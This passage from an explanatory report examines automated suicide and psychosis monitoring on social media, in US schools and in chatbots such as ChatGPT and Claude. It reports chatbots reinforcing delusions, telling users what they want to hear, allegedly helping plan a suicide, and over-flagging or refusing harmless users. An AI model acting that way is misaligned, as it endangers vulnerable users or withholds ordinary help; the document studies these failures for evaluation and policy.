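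Gulino and Petrucci present the system as a first filter to support clinical judgment. They leave validation against clinical samples to future work, so for now "severe" means only that the model found several of the listed emotions in one post.

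## Monitoring on social media and in schools: what happened to those flagged

Monitoring systems used outside research send their output to someone who knows the writer or can find them, such as a friend, a school counsellor, a parent or a police officer. Most of these systems produce risk alerts rather than disorder labels. Their operators have seldom published how often the alerts were right, but there is a fair amount of evidence about what people did with them.

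### A charity's emails to worried friends

Samaritans Radar was a free Twitter plug-in launched on 29 October 2014 by Samaritans, a British suicide prevention charity. Someone who was worried about a friend could sign up to monitor the friend's account, and the program checked new tweets for keywords and phrases that might mean the friend was struggling to cope. If a tweet matched, the program emailed only the person who had signed up, with a link to advice on offering support. By the charity's own account, nobody notified the people whose tweets the program checked or asked for their consent.

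Samaritans wanted to give people a second chance to see a worrying tweet they had missed. The aim was modest, and Ruth's sister might have been glad of the email on Friday night. The charity also relied on a 2013 study that had found an association between suicide rates and the rate of tweets from users who seemed at risk of suicide. Such a correlation may help researchers follow a whole population, but it gives little reason to think that any particular tweet comes from someone in danger.

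Some of the most serious objections came from Twitter users in the mental health community, who went to the site for support and company. They feared that people would censor their own tweets once they knew Radar might forward them. This could also keep Radar from working, since it could not detect despair that people had stopped posting about. A bully could also sign up as easily as a friend and get an email whenever the victim seemed to be struggling.

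Samaritans suspended Radar on 7 November, nine days after the launch. A week later it apologised for any stress it had caused and said it had learned it must consult more widely. It closed the plug-in permanently on 10 March 2015 and deleted all the data, so nobody can check how often the emails concerned someone really at risk.

Radar needed volunteers to receive its emails, but a platform can scan every account and have its own staff review the results. Facebook announced such a system in November 2017. Software flagged posts and live videos that suggested suicidal intent, employees reviewed them, and in urgent cases the company contacted local emergency services. Facebook did not roll out the system in the European Union.

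Platforms also look for threats of violence. In *Schools are using AI to spy on students*, an Associated Press investigation, Lurye (2025) describes a teenage girl who joked about school shootings in a private Snapchat story. Snapchat's software detected the joke, the company alerted the FBI, and officers arrested her at school within hours.

### Software that reads school accounts

Schools in the United States monitor far more systematically. Nearly every child there received a school laptop or tablet during the pandemic, and students use these devices to write about much more than schoolwork. According to RAND's *Schools Let AI Spy on Kids with Hopes of Preventing Suicide* (2024), administrators increasingly use monitoring software because they face a youth suicide crisis without enough money or staff.

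In *'Why does my boyfriend hit me?'*, an investigation by the Seattle Times and the Associated Press, Bryan and Lurye (2025) report that about 1,500 school districts use software from the company Gaggle to track some six million students. Gaggle's algorithm scans what students write or search for on school devices at any hour, and on their own devices when they log in to a school account. When it detects a possible sign of bullying, self-harm, suicide or violence, it sends a screenshot to a human reviewer at the company. If the reviewer thinks it might be serious, Gaggle alerts the school, and if the danger seems imminent, it phones the school. In the rare cases where nobody answers, it may ask the police for a welfare check, a visit to see whether the student is safe.

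Gaggle has many competitors. O'Daffer, Liu and Bloss (2025), in *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth*, tried to find every company that sells such monitoring to American schools. They found 169 candidates in public purchasing records and an index of educational software, and narrowed these to 14 companies that monitor students and tie alerts to named individuals. They then coded the content of each company's website as it appeared in the first half of 2024.

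Twelve of the 14 companies monitored students around the clock, wherever they were. Ten said they used AI to flag activity, and six said staff reviewed the flags. Five covered at least some activity on students' own computers and phones. Two reported contacting the police after hours when they thought it necessary. Four gave individual students a "wellness" or "risk" score, which administrators could view for one student, a class or a whole school. Of the companies' outputs, this score is the closest to a disorder label because it applies to the student rather than to a message, although it names no condition.

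Company websites are advertising, as O'Daffer and colleagues acknowledge, and may not match what the companies do. O'Daffer and colleagues list Gaggle among the companies without human review, but Bryan and Lurye describe human review as a normal step in Gaggle's process. If the reporters are right, at least seven of the companies have people check alerts, and any false alarms from Gaggle that reached a school would have got past a human reviewer as well as the algorithm.

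### What set off the alerts

School districts keep different records, so their figures can't be compared directly. The table gives the figures Lurye and Bryan obtained for four districts that used Gaggle.

| District | Period | Alerts | What the records add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawrence, Kansas | 10 months | More than 1,200 incidents | Officials judged almost two-thirds to be nonissues |
| Vancouver, Washington | October 2023 to October 2024 | Nearly 2,200 students, about 10% of enrolment | At one arts school, about 1 in 4 students |
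| Owasso, Oklahoma | 2023–24 school year | Close to 1,000 | 281 concerned suicide and 168 harassment |
| Polk County, Florida | Four years | Nearly 500 | 72 involuntary hospitalisations |

The most useful figures on false alarms come from the Lawrence school district. Companies keep such figures to themselves, and these are known only because the Associated Press obtained the district's data through a public records request. Homework set off more than 200 false alarms. Natasha Torkzaban, who graduated in 2024, told Lurye that the software had flagged her for editing a friend's college essay because the essay contained the words "mental health". Ernala and colleagues' classifier, trained on followers of a schizophrenia support account, also put heavy weight on those two words.

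Gaggle also flagged a photography class's pictures as nudity and automatically deleted them from the students' online storage. The school called the students to the principal's office, where those with backup copies showed that the flag was a mistake. The district later adjusted the settings to reduce false alerts.

These findings don't show how often disorder labels are wrong. Gaggle's alerts cover violence, bullying and nudity as well as self-harm, and in Owasso only 28% of them concerned suicide. "Nonissue" means an official judged that the school didn't need to act, and no clinician examined the students. An official might dismiss an alert about a student whose serious illness wasn't obvious, or take one seriously when the student was fine.

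For the same reason, the remaining third should not be read as confirmed cases of suicide risk. An alert can count as an issue if the student is merely upset, which is a far easier standard to meet than predicting a rare event like suicide.

Very little is known about students whom the software missed. Student journalists in Lawrence tested Gaggle by writing messages about self-harm, which it failed to detect, according to *School District Seeks Dismissal of Spying Suit*. These tests can't establish how often the software misses students in real trouble, who may write quite differently, but they show that it can miss an explicit reference to self-harm.

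In Vancouver, reporters asked the school district what kind of content triggered alerts, and it accidentally gave them access to almost 3,500 flagged student documents, with the names left in and no password. Students had written about depression, heartbreak, addiction and eating disorders. The documents included poems, college essays and role-play sessions with chatbots. Over 1,000 of the flags were for suicide and almost 800 were for threats of violence. Many of the alerts were serious, but others came from writing such as a silly chat between friends or an essay on the importance of consent.

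One of the false alarms concerned Bryn Foster, a student at the Vancouver School of Arts and Academics, who had written a short story with a mildly violent scene. Alerts involved about a quarter of the school's students, compared with a tenth across the district. Its students may be more troubled than others, but they may also just write more stories, and a program that can't reliably tell fiction from confession would then flag them more often.

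A flagging rate of 10% a year isn't obviously too high. *Association of Online Risk Factors With Subsequent Youth Suicide-Related Behaviors* (Sumner, Ferguson and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2019 survey in which 18.8% of American high school students said they had seriously considered attempting suicide. A program could flag a tenth of students and still miss most of the students who had considered it. Judging the Vancouver figure would require comparing the flagged students with those who were actually at risk, and neither the district nor Gaggle has published such a comparison.

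### What an alert can lead to

The mildest result of an alert is a conversation. A Vancouver counsellor told Bryan and Lurye that they received three or four alerts a month. Chele Pierce, a counsellor at one of the district's high schools, said that even a less serious alert gave her a chance to meet a student she might not have met before. The school called Bryn Foster to the principal's office over her story. She was glad that staff were being careful but thought it "a bit much". If every alert ended in a conversation, a district might reasonably accept many false alarms.

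In about half of the cases the Vancouver counsellor handled, the district contacted the parents immediately. Often the family had no idea anything was wrong, and the call led to help. But some of what students write is about their parents. KNKX's *WA school districts monitoring thousands of students 24/7* (2025), an interview with Bryan, mentions students who emailed teachers saying their father was abusive at home. A school that phoned the father about such an alert could put the child in more danger.

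Disclosure can do harm even when an alert is correct. The Vancouver documents suggest that alerts may have outed six or more students to staff, because the flagged writing dealt with their sexuality, their being transgender or their gender dysphoria. In Durham, North Carolina, which began a pilot of Gaggle in 2021, an advocate told the school board that a self-harm alert had led to a student being outed to an unsupportive family. Another student confided something private in an assignment on mental health after the teacher promised confidentiality. Gaggle alerted school officials, and a classmate later said that nobody in the room, including the teacher, had known about the pilot. Surveys found that most Durham staff considered the software helpful, but the board voted in 2023 to stop using it because it decided that the benefits did not justify the risk of outing students or damaging their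 trust in adults.

In a misclassification study, the Durham self-harm alert would count as a true positive if the student was at risk. The alert caused harm because of who received the information, so a more accurate algorithm would not have prevented it.

The Pitch's *Some Missouri schools use AI, digital tools to prevent suicides* reports that districts using GoGuardian's Beacon often rely on local police to check on a student when an urgent alert arrives at night, when few school counsellors are on duty. A police visit may save a life if the student is in immediate danger, but a false alert can bring police to a family's door because of something their child typed.

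The harshest case on record involved a supposed threat rather than mental illness. In August 2023, a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee was chatting with classmates who had teased her about her tan by calling her Mexican. When a friend asked about her plans, she replied, "on Thursday we kill all the Mexico's." Gaggle flagged the message. A new state law required schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately, and officers arrested her that morning. According to her parents' lawsuit, the authorities interrogated and strip-searched her and kept her in a cell overnight, and her parents could not speak to her until the next day. A court then ordered eight weeks of house arrest, 20 days at an alternative school and a psychological evaluation.

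Her mother called the comment wrong and stupid but said the context showed it was no threat. Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, agreed that the school should have treated it as "a teachable moment". He thought the district had misused a product meant to catch problems before they reached the police. He is partly right, since the law and the officers put her in jail for a night over an offensive joke. But a company that sells alerts to schools in a state with such a law can expect some alerts to lead to arrests.

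The outcome closest to psychiatry is involuntary examination. Florida's Baker Act allows the authorities to have someone who poses a risk to themselves or others evaluated against their will. In Polk County, officers told public school board meetings that nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years had led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations, roughly one for every seven alerts. Polk has more than 100,000 students, several times as many as Vancouver, where alerts involved nearly 2,200 students in a single year. The 500 are therefore probably only the alerts that reached the county's school safety programme, and one in seven is not the chance that a flagged student will be hospitalised.

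There is no public count of how many of the 72 students were in danger. Someone had to decide that each student met the law's standard, so the software did not commit anyone on its own, and some of these students may be alive because it flagged them. But a mistake can do serious harm. Sam Boyd, an attorney with the Southern Poverty Law Center, told Lurye that a very large number of children remember involuntary examination as traumatic and damaging rather than helpful. A child who learns that writing about despair leads to a locked ward may be less willing to write or talk about it again.

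Some students already avoid revealing their troubles on school devices. The Vancouver counsellor found Gaggle good at catching suicidal thoughts and self-harm, but said students "find a workaround once they know they are getting flagged". Zoe Reiland, a student in Owasso, was so alarmed to learn of the monitoring that she stopped looking up anything personal on her school laptop, including questions about her periods. Her father had asked whether she could use her own computer instead, but the district refused.

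### The case for monitoring

Many people who work with these alerts want to keep them. Andy Meyer, a high school principal in Vancouver, said you can't put a price on protecting students. Officials in Lawrence said Gaggle had detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence, and one school board member described the false alarms and loss of privacy as a trade "for the greater good". Owasso officials believed the software had saved lives, although they kept no figures on how well it worked. Patterson argues that school computers are the wrong place for unlimited self-exploration, because a school will be held liable if a student uses one to make a threat.

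Staff who have seen an alert arrive in time have evidence that monitoring can help. But they can't know how many of those students a friend or teacher would have noticed anyway, and they seldom hear about students the software missed.

The most striking success comes from the Highline district near Seattle, which has since stopped using Gaggle. Susan Enfield, its former superintendent, recalled a middle school student who was possibly being trafficked. The student was shy but knew that staff could read what she typed, so she described her situation on the school computer, and the school got her help. The monitoring worked because she knew about it and chose to use it, unlike the people whose tweets Radar forwarded. A confidential way to write to a counsellor might have helped her just as much.

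GoGuardian (2025) makes a much larger claim for Beacon, estimating that the product has kept 18,623 students from physical harm since March 2020. Prevented harm can't be observed, so the estimate depends on how many flagged students the company assumes would otherwise have been hurt. If it counts most serious alerts as harm prevented, false positives will raise the total.

The company also credits Beacon with a fall in student suicides in Neosho, Missouri, from an average of two a year to none. At that earlier rate, a year without any would occur by chance about once in seven years. Several such years in a row would be much less likely, but other things may have changed in the district. Also, a district that buys the software after an unusually bad period can expect fewer deaths afterwards whether or not the software works.

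### Research on whether it works

*A National Evaluation of GoGuardian Beacon and Youth Suicide Trends*, the comparison GoGuardian relies on most, used a difference-in-differences design to compare changes in youth suicide rates in 65 counties with sustained Beacon use and 1,236 other counties. The two groups had similar rates before the pandemic. In 2021 and 2022, rates were on average 26.4% lower in the Beacon counties, and the difference remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for demographic and regional factors.

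This is stronger evidence than an anecdote, and the similar rates beforehand make the comparison fairer. According to the preprint, its findings support only limited conclusions about cause. Districts that kept paying for Beacon through the pandemic may also have hired more counsellors or reopened sooner, and counting only sustained users leaves out places that tried the product and stopped using it. A county's suicide rate also includes young people who never had a monitored device, so a drop of a quarter would be a remarkably large effect for software that reads only school devices and accounts. That is a reason to suspect that something else contributed.

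Sumner and colleagues studied a different product, Bark, which more than 2,600 districts used at the time. Four of the eleven authors worked for Bark, and most of the others worked for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The researchers compared the earlier online activity of 227 students who had triggered a severe alert with that of students who had not been selected for that group. A severe alert meant that a student had written something that suggested a recent or imminent suicide attempt or self-harm. The researchers matched each of the 227 with five students at the same school who had been monitored since the same day and sent a similar amount of email.

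Students with a severe alert had more prior alerts of nearly every kind, including cyberbullying, profanity and depression. Students with five or more of the eight kinds of prior alert had about 79 times the odds of a severe alert compared with students who had none, although the confidence interval is wide (34 to 180). Taken at face value, this suggests that a school could identify a student at high risk well before a crisis.

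But the outcome was an alert, not a confirmed suicide attempt. Trained reviewers read every severe alert and checked that the student was writing about themselves. This rules out some obvious mistakes but doesn't establish that the student had attempted suicide or was about to. Bark's software also detected both the earlier risk factors and the severe statements, so a student who writes bluntly about feelings could trigger both without being in more danger than a reserved classmate. Tests of classifiers against proxy labels have the same weakness. The paper reports an accuracy above 95% for severe alerts, but nobody compared the alerts with hospital records or interviewed the students.

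Independent researchers have mostly found that the evidence is missing. A 2023 study by RAND, a research organisation, found only "scant evidence" of either benefits or risks, as Bryan and Lurye report. But according to K-12 Dive, school staff and healthcare providers told the RAND team of cases in which the tools had worked. In an essay for TIME, the RAND researchers pointed out that no study had looked at how many at-risk students the programs failed to flag. They added that no one had documented how schools and police responded to alerts, or whether flagged students got care or had a violent encounter with an officer.

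Interviews can show that monitoring sometimes helps, but not how often, or whether it does more good than spending the same money another way. Vancouver's contract cost $328,036 for three school years, or only about $5 per student a year. The same money would pay for about one extra counsellor, who couldn't read everything that some 22,000 students write. But software can't counsel students, and Benjamin Boudreaux, a co-author of the RAND study, said that more alerts will not improve suicide prevention in a school that lacks the counsellors to answer them.

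A proper trial of monitoring software in schools would be feasible, as Sekhar and colleagues' trial of depression screening in Pennsylvania high schools shows. Districts about to buy the software could introduce it in some schools a year before others and record what happened after each alert. They would need a very large number of students to detect any change in suicides, but far fewer to learn how many alerts were correct and how many flagged students received care.

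### The lawsuit in Lawrence

The Lawrence school district signed a $162,000 contract with Gaggle in 2023. Editors of the high school newspaper objected that the software gave administrators access to confidential reporting material, and in April 2024 the district agreed to exempt student journalists. The students say the district never honoured the exemption. Nine current and former students sued the district in August 2025, alleging that the monitoring violated the First Amendment, which protects speech and the press, and the Fourth, which prohibits unreasonable searches.

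The district had by then let its Gaggle contract lapse. The Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence school district ceases its use of student-monitoring software Gaggle* quotes the superintendent's declaration that the district had "stopped using Gaggle to monitor students". The district had switched to ManagedMethods, a similar product, without announcing it or holding a school board vote. The public learned of the switch only when the district's lawyers cited it as a reason to dismiss the case.

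Judge Kathryn Vratil rejected that argument in April 2026. She found that apart from changing supplier, the district had not "ceased or altered" the behaviour the students were challenging, according to The Lawrence Times' *Lawrence school district must answer record requests from plaintiffs*. She allowed the constitutional claims against the district to continue, but dismissed the claims of students who had already graduated, since the district no longer monitored them. She also removed the school board and two administrators from the case.

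A second dispute grew out of the first because the district took months to respond when student journalists asked for contracts and internal messages about the switch. The superintendent testified that the district was worried about student privacy and that the requests were broader than any it had received before. Vratil ruled that the district had broken the state's open records law and had not acted in good faith. Lawrence Journal-World's *Federal judge orders Lawrence school district to pay attorney fees to students* (2026) reports that she described the district's response in her order as "drawn out, hollow and perplexing". The fees came to more than $113,000, according to Schneider (2026), in *Kansas students win records battle in ongoing AI lawsuit*. That is about 70% of what the district had agreed to pay Gaggle.

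These rulings do not decide whether the monitoring was lawful. The Lawrence Journal-World reports that the district denies violating the First Amendment and argues that the material Gaggle flagged was not protected speech. The district also says it needs monitoring software to comply with laws such as the Children's Internet Protection Act. O'Daffer and colleagues describe that act as requiring web filters, which block certain sites, and they treat software that traces flagged writing to a named student as different and more invasive. A jury trial is due to start on 4 January 2027, and the court expects it to last eight to ten days.

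## Chatbots that watch their users for signs of crisis

Chatbot companies have an advantage over schools and social networks because their users write directly to the software, sometimes for months, and it can ask them what a worrying sentence meant. But the chatbot also has to reply. If Ruth types her Friday sentence into ChatGPT, even a reply with tips for finding a new job would imply that she is not in danger.

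### Deaths, delusions and lawsuits

In 2025 OpenAI faced a wrongful death lawsuit over a teenager's suicide. The suit alleged that he had told ChatGPT about four earlier attempts and that the chatbot then helped him plan his death, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT can reach out to a friend if you're at risk*. Axios' *Study* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and other companies face several lawsuits over suicides, that state and federal regulators have expressed concern, and that Florida has sued OpenAI.

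Other cases involve people who developed delusions during very long conversations with a chatbot. Some were admitted to a psychiatric hospital, and news reports have linked several deaths to extended chatbot use. Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026), in *"AI Psychosis" in Context*, argue that the popular term "AI psychosis" overstates the clinical picture. Most of those affected have delusions, often grandiose ones, but not the hallucinations or disordered thinking typical of a psychotic illness. Some already had a psychiatric disorder or had been sleeping badly, while others had no psychiatric history. Nobody can yet tell which delusions a chatbot caused, which it worsened, and which would have developed anyway.

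The companies therefore have to look for both suicidal users, who may need a person's help quickly, and users with a growing delusion, who need the chatbot to stop agreeing with them. The chatbot can do that only if something in the system distinguishes a delusion from an unusual opinion.

### OpenAI's estimates of how many users are in crisis

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates that 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent. The two groups overlap somewhat. With 900 million weekly users, the figure in NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026), these shares come to about 630,000 and 1.35 million people.

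To produce the estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what such conversations look like, had outside mental health experts review its definitions, and looked for matches in real ChatGPT traffic. It called the results an initial analysis and warned that they "may change materially" as its definitions and methods improve. It also said that small differences in measurement can change the numbers a lot because these conversations are so rare.

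That warning matters because a detector that wrongly flagged 0.07% of healthy users would produce a rate of 0.07% even if no user were psychotic or manic. The estimate could also be much too low, since many people with these conditions won't reveal them to a chatbot in a given week. It is based on what users wrote, and nobody interviewed them, so it is not a count of people with a disorder.

OpenAI says in a footnote that it has to "tolerate some false positives" to find a useful share of unsafe conversations. It compares the problem to testing for a rare disease, but it doesn't report what share of its own flags are wrong.

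OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are not known to have published false positive rates for their crisis detectors. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, acknowledges in *Our Approach to User Safety* that its detection systems can produce both false positives and false negatives. In tests with invented messages about suicide and self-harm, Anthropic found that two of its models refused 0.075% of harmless requests, such as questions about research on suicide prevention. This is not the false positive rate of its crisis detector, because a separate program decides which users see a crisis message.

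### Trusted Contact, step by step

OpenAI began offering adults a form of risk alert on 7 May 2026. *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) explains how it works.

Ruth first has to opt in by naming one adult in her settings, say her sister, who receives an invitation that explains the role. The feature becomes active only if her sister accepts within a week. If her sister declines, Ruth can choose someone else. Ruth can change or remove her contact at any time, and her sister can also withdraw.

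Some weeks later, OpenAI's automated monitoring detects that Ruth may be talking about self-harm in a way that suggests a serious safety concern. ChatGPT tells her that the company may notify her sister. It encourages her to contact her sister herself and suggests ways to start the conversation.

A small team of specially trained people then reviews the situation, which OpenAI aims to do in under an hour. If the reviewers share the concern, her sister gets an email, a text message or a notification in the app. The message, as quoted by Engadget, says Ruth "may be going through a difficult time" and encourages her sister to check in. Her sister can open further details to learn that the conversation touched on suicide, but she gets no transcript or quotations. There is also a link to advice on how to handle a talk about suicide.

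This fixes much of what was wrong with Samaritans Radar, which forwarded people's tweets to followers they hadn't chosen. Ruth knows about the monitoring, picks the recipient and gets a warning before anyone else hears. The warning also gives her a chance to ring her sister first, which might be the best outcome even if the alert is wrong.

The human review is harder to judge, because the reviewers work from what Ruth typed and may repeat the detector's mistakes. Her sister is better placed, because she can phone Ruth. But the notice leaves out what Ruth wrote, so her sister can't see that "I can't do this any more" was about a job. She will know only that trained staff at a large company were worried about suicide. OpenAI concedes that a notification "may not always reflect exactly what someone is experiencing".

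Trusted Contact builds on ChatGPT's existing parental alerts, which can notify a parent or guardian when a teenager's linked account shows signs of acute distress. The main difference is that the teenager's alert goes to a parent or guardian, whereas Ruth can pass over a relative she fears. As with the school alerts described earlier, even an accurate message can harm a child if it reaches the wrong adult. "Acute distress" also sounds like a broader trigger than talk of self-harm that raises a serious safety concern. If OpenAI applies the words as written, a teenager who is distraught about a break-up but in no danger could set off an alert.

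### What Anthropic told Claude about mania and psychosis

Trusted Contact deals with self-harm. Anthropic relied partly on the chatbot itself to deal with delusions. Its *System Prompts* (2026) includes the 5 August 2025 version of the system prompt for Claude's website and apps, the instructions the model receives at the start of every conversation. Anthropic told Claude to look out for signs that someone might "unknowingly" be experiencing symptoms such as mania, psychosis, dissociation or a loss of attachment to reality. Claude was then to avoid reinforcing the beliefs, share its concerns "explicitly and openly", and perhaps suggest that the person talk to a professional or someone they trusted. It was also to stay vigilant for "escalating detachment from reality" in conversations that began harmlessly.

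There were good reasons for this. A chatbot that helps a manic user plan to spend their savings does damage, and the user may not know they are ill. But the word "unknowingly" makes a false alarm difficult to correct. If Claude suspects that a user is losing touch with reality and the user says they are fine, Claude can't take that as evidence of a mistake, because a user who was ill without knowing it would say the same. The instructions also set no threshold, such as how many signs Claude should wait for or how long they should last.

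Some users felt that Claude was treating them as patients. For example, after Anthropic gave Claude a memory that carries over between conversations in October 2025 and added instructions to prevent emotional dependence, users complained that the instructions counted harmless remarks, such as telling Claude that talking to it helps, as signs of dependence. They objected that people with a serious problem would be unlikely to put it that way, and that the suspicion would spoil ordinary conversations. The complaints were about dependence rather than psychosis and came from people who felt strongly enough to post, so they don't show how many users felt wrongly judged or how often Claude told a healthy person that they seemed manic or delusional.

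Anthropic's later instructions were more careful about such judgements. The table compares the August 2025 text with the versions from April 2026 (for Claude Opus 4.7) and September 2026 (in Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1*, 2026).

| Subject | August 2025 | April 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs of mania or psychosis | Don't reinforce the beliefs; share concerns openly | Same | Same, but validate the person's emotions |
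| A user who disagrees with Claude | No rule | Reasonable disagreement is not detachment from reality | Same as April |
| Questions to assess a user's safety | No rule | Avoid them in a suspected crisis | No rule |
| Naming a disorder | No rule | No rule | Don't name a diagnosis the person hasn't raised |

The April rule on disagreement removes the worst feature of the 2025 text, which treated arguing with Claude as a symptom. The September rule on diagnosis goes further. Claude may describe what someone is going through and suggest a doctor, but it may not call the experience "depression" unless the person has used the word. Anthropic explains that Claude depends on what the user types and can't verify it. A handful of posts can't support a disorder label for much the same reason.

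Claude must tell people openly when it is concerned that they may be losing touch with reality, and it should also avoid making claims about their mental state. These rules are in some tension, but Claude can probably follow both by sticking to what the person has reported. For example, if someone writes that they haven't slept for four nights and have a secret mission, Claude could say that these things are worrying and that they should see a doctor soon, without mentioning mania.

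Willison (2026), in *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, tracks each published version of Claude's system prompt and points out that Anthropic leaves important parts unpublished. His automated comparison also shows that the September version dropped rules that had stopped Claude from thanking people for reaching out or inviting them to keep talking, a change more relevant to the users' complaints about dependence.

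### Users who needed more than they got

Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old former public health policy analyst, died by suicide in February 2025. She had told ChatGPT, which she used as a therapist called Harry, how bad things were, but she hadn't told her parents, her best friend or her human therapist. Months after her death, her best friend visited the family, asked to see Rottenberg's laptop and found nearly 1,800 pages of conversations with ChatGPT.

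NPR reports that ChatGPT recommended 988, the American crisis line, but it is unclear whether Rottenberg contacted it. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins, told NPR that someone who intends to die needs to be connected to a person trained to assess the risk. Rottenberg's mother, Laura Reiley, believes that the chatbot kept her daughter from opening up to others. Nobody can know whether an alert would have saved her. Trusted Contact did not exist yet, and someone hiding her thoughts from everyone close to her might not have signed up for it. But the case strongly suggests that missed warnings are a danger as well as false alarms, because her own words showed she was at risk and nobody who could have acted on them saw them.

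It also illustrates a wider problem, in which a chatbot recognises a crisis but does too little. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the users' side of 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm. For each conversation, they also agreed on a list of things a good reply should do, such as acknowledging the distress, calming the situation or naming a suitable crisis service. The researchers tested 25 models on the conversations, and a panel of three AI judges checked the replies against the lists. The panel agreed with individual clinicians slightly more than the clinicians agreed with one another.

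In 35.3% of the conversations where a model met every criterion for recognising the crisis, it missed at least one step the clinicians had specified for getting the person help. The best model missed a step in 15.9% of the crises it recognised, and the worst in 69.6%.

A chatbot could miss a referral step by giving general advice to call a helpline when the clinician had wanted a particular service. Rein and colleagues examined 200 of the conversations with a missed step and found that 94.5% offered some route to human help, and 77% named a crisis line or emergency service. Only 5.5% offered nothing at any point, equivalent to about 2% of all the crises that the models recognised. The summary of Nix (2026), in *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*, says that chatbots "frequently fail to refer users to resources", which encourages the mistaken conclusion that they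 give no referral a third of the time.

Two per cent would still be a lot of people at ChatGPT's scale, and Rottenberg's case suggests that a phone number to call may not be enough. In another 12.5% of the 200 conversations, the model had offered help earlier but not in its last reply. The median model met 94.5% of the criteria for avoiding harmful content but only 46% of those for calming the situation. For recognising signs of crisis, the median was 82.5%, but Llama 4 Maverick met just 20.2% of the criteria.

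The researchers then showed models pairs of replies and asked which was the better one to send. Most of the missed marks were on criteria that a model could apply when someone spelled them out, yet it still preferred the reply that failed them. When the criterion concerned getting help, 39.4% of the models' explanations explicitly justified leaving it out. So the missed marks seem to have less to do with ability than with how much intervention a situation calls for, which clinicians may also disagree about. The scores also favour long replies. The top-scoring model wrote a median of 747 words, which is a lot to read in a crisis.

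More encouragingly, a separate evaluation suggests that chatbots are improving quickly. Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, simulated more than 50,000 conversations between users in crisis and 77 versions of models released from May 2024 to July 2026. GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 reinforced delusions or mania in 69% to 82% of the relevant conversations. The newest models did so in 2% to 36%, and almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide.

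Chatbots still struggled when signs of suicide risk appeared in an ordinary task. A user might ask for help with a farewell letter or a short story about suicide and include details that suggest the piece is about them. Axios reports that newer models often suggest support but still write the piece. A stricter model would refuse more of these requests, including some from novelists.

### Why finding more people produces more false alarms

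A company that wants its chatbot to miss fewer users in crisis can gather better evidence about each user or act on weaker evidence. Acting on weaker evidence is quicker, since the company only has to lower a cutoff or add a line to the chatbot's instructions, but the chatbot will then flag more users who are fine.

If OpenAI's 0.15% figure is right, 15 of every 10,000 weekly users have expressed suicidal plans or intent. With error rates invented for illustration, a strict detector might find 9 of them and wrongly flag 10 other people, while a looser setting might find 12 and wrongly flag 100. The looser setting finds three more people but also raises 90 more false alarms, and the share of flags that are correct drops from 47% to 11%. Among 900 million users, that would mean 270,000 more people found each week and 8.1 million more false alarms.

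Many people would accept that trade-off if a false alarm meant a helpline number on the screen. Anthropic does, telling users in *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude*, "We'd rather offer support when it's not needed than miss an opportunity" to help. Its detector flags fiction about suicide as well as possible suicidal thoughts, and the helpline message can also appear when someone asks how to help a friend, according to Anthropic's protocol for suicide risk. The same cutoff would be far too low for a system that contacted relatives, and 8.1 million extra cases a week would overwhelm a small team of reviewers.

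The risk of lawsuits also gives companies a reason to flag too many users rather than too few. A user whom a chatbot wrongly tells to seek help will probably just be annoyed, but if a user dies after months of conversation, the family can sue, and the transcript will be evidence.

Most of the published tests include only people in trouble, which adds to the pressure to overdetect crises. Every conversation in DistressBench concerns suicide or self-harm, and Transluce simulated users in crisis. A model that assumed everyone was suicidal would lose few points on criteria for recognising distress or naming a helpline. Language models already tend to overrate distress in short posts, and a benchmark without healthy users can't measure whether a new model does this more.

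The study by Nicholls and colleagues has the same limitation. A researcher posed as Lee, a depressed and isolated man who gradually became convinced that the world was a computer simulation, and built up a 116-turn conversation with an OpenAI model. The team then gave five models none, part or all of that conversation and tested how they responded to further messages. GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro tended to do worse as the history grew. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant did better, using the history as evidence that something was wrong. That is encouraging, since a long conversation shows whether a belief persists and how it affects the person's life. But philosophers also discuss whether the world is a simulation, and the study didn't test whether the safer models would also respond to a healthy philosophy student as if something were wrong.

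Anthropic had newer models continue real older conversations that users had shared, and checked whether the models stopped telling people what they wanted to hear. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 37% of cases and Claude Opus 4.5 in only 10%. The company attributes Haiku's better score to training that emphasised pushing back, which users could find excessive. It had reduced that tendency in Opus.

### Designs that ease the conflict

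The most direct remedy is for the chatbot to ask Ruth whether she means the job or is having thoughts of ending her life. Her sentence is ambiguous, and no cutoff will settle what "this" refers to. Her answer would be new evidence, so asking can reduce both false alarms and missed cases. The April 2026 rule against safety questions was therefore a real loss, though Anthropic may have had reasons for not wanting a chatbot to conduct a clinical assessment. Now that the rule is gone, Claude has more room to find out what someone means before reacting.

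When a chatbot asks, a person may lie, especially if they know that a frank answer could lead to a message being sent to their sister. But people do tell chatbots things they tell nobody else, and Rottenberg's conversations suggest that a direct question would sometimes get a direct answer. How the chatbot then responds also matters. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025) warns that a chatbot that withdraws once someone mentions suicide may leave them feeling dismissed and discourage them from seeking help. In the Lee experiment, the safer models often stayed in the conversation and admitted their earlier mistakes, so that their change of tone would not feel like a betrayal.

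A chatbot can also offer help without naming a disorder. If Ruth hasn't slept and feels hopeless, it can tell her that this sounds exhausting, that a doctor could help, and that a crisis line is open tonight. This is useful whether she has depression, another illness or a bad employer. If the chatbot has misjudged her, it has given her a phone number she didn't need, but not a false diagnosis. People who are ill do lose some clarity, because a name for their condition can help them look for the right treatment. They can still raise the name themselves, and under the September instructions Claude may then discuss it.

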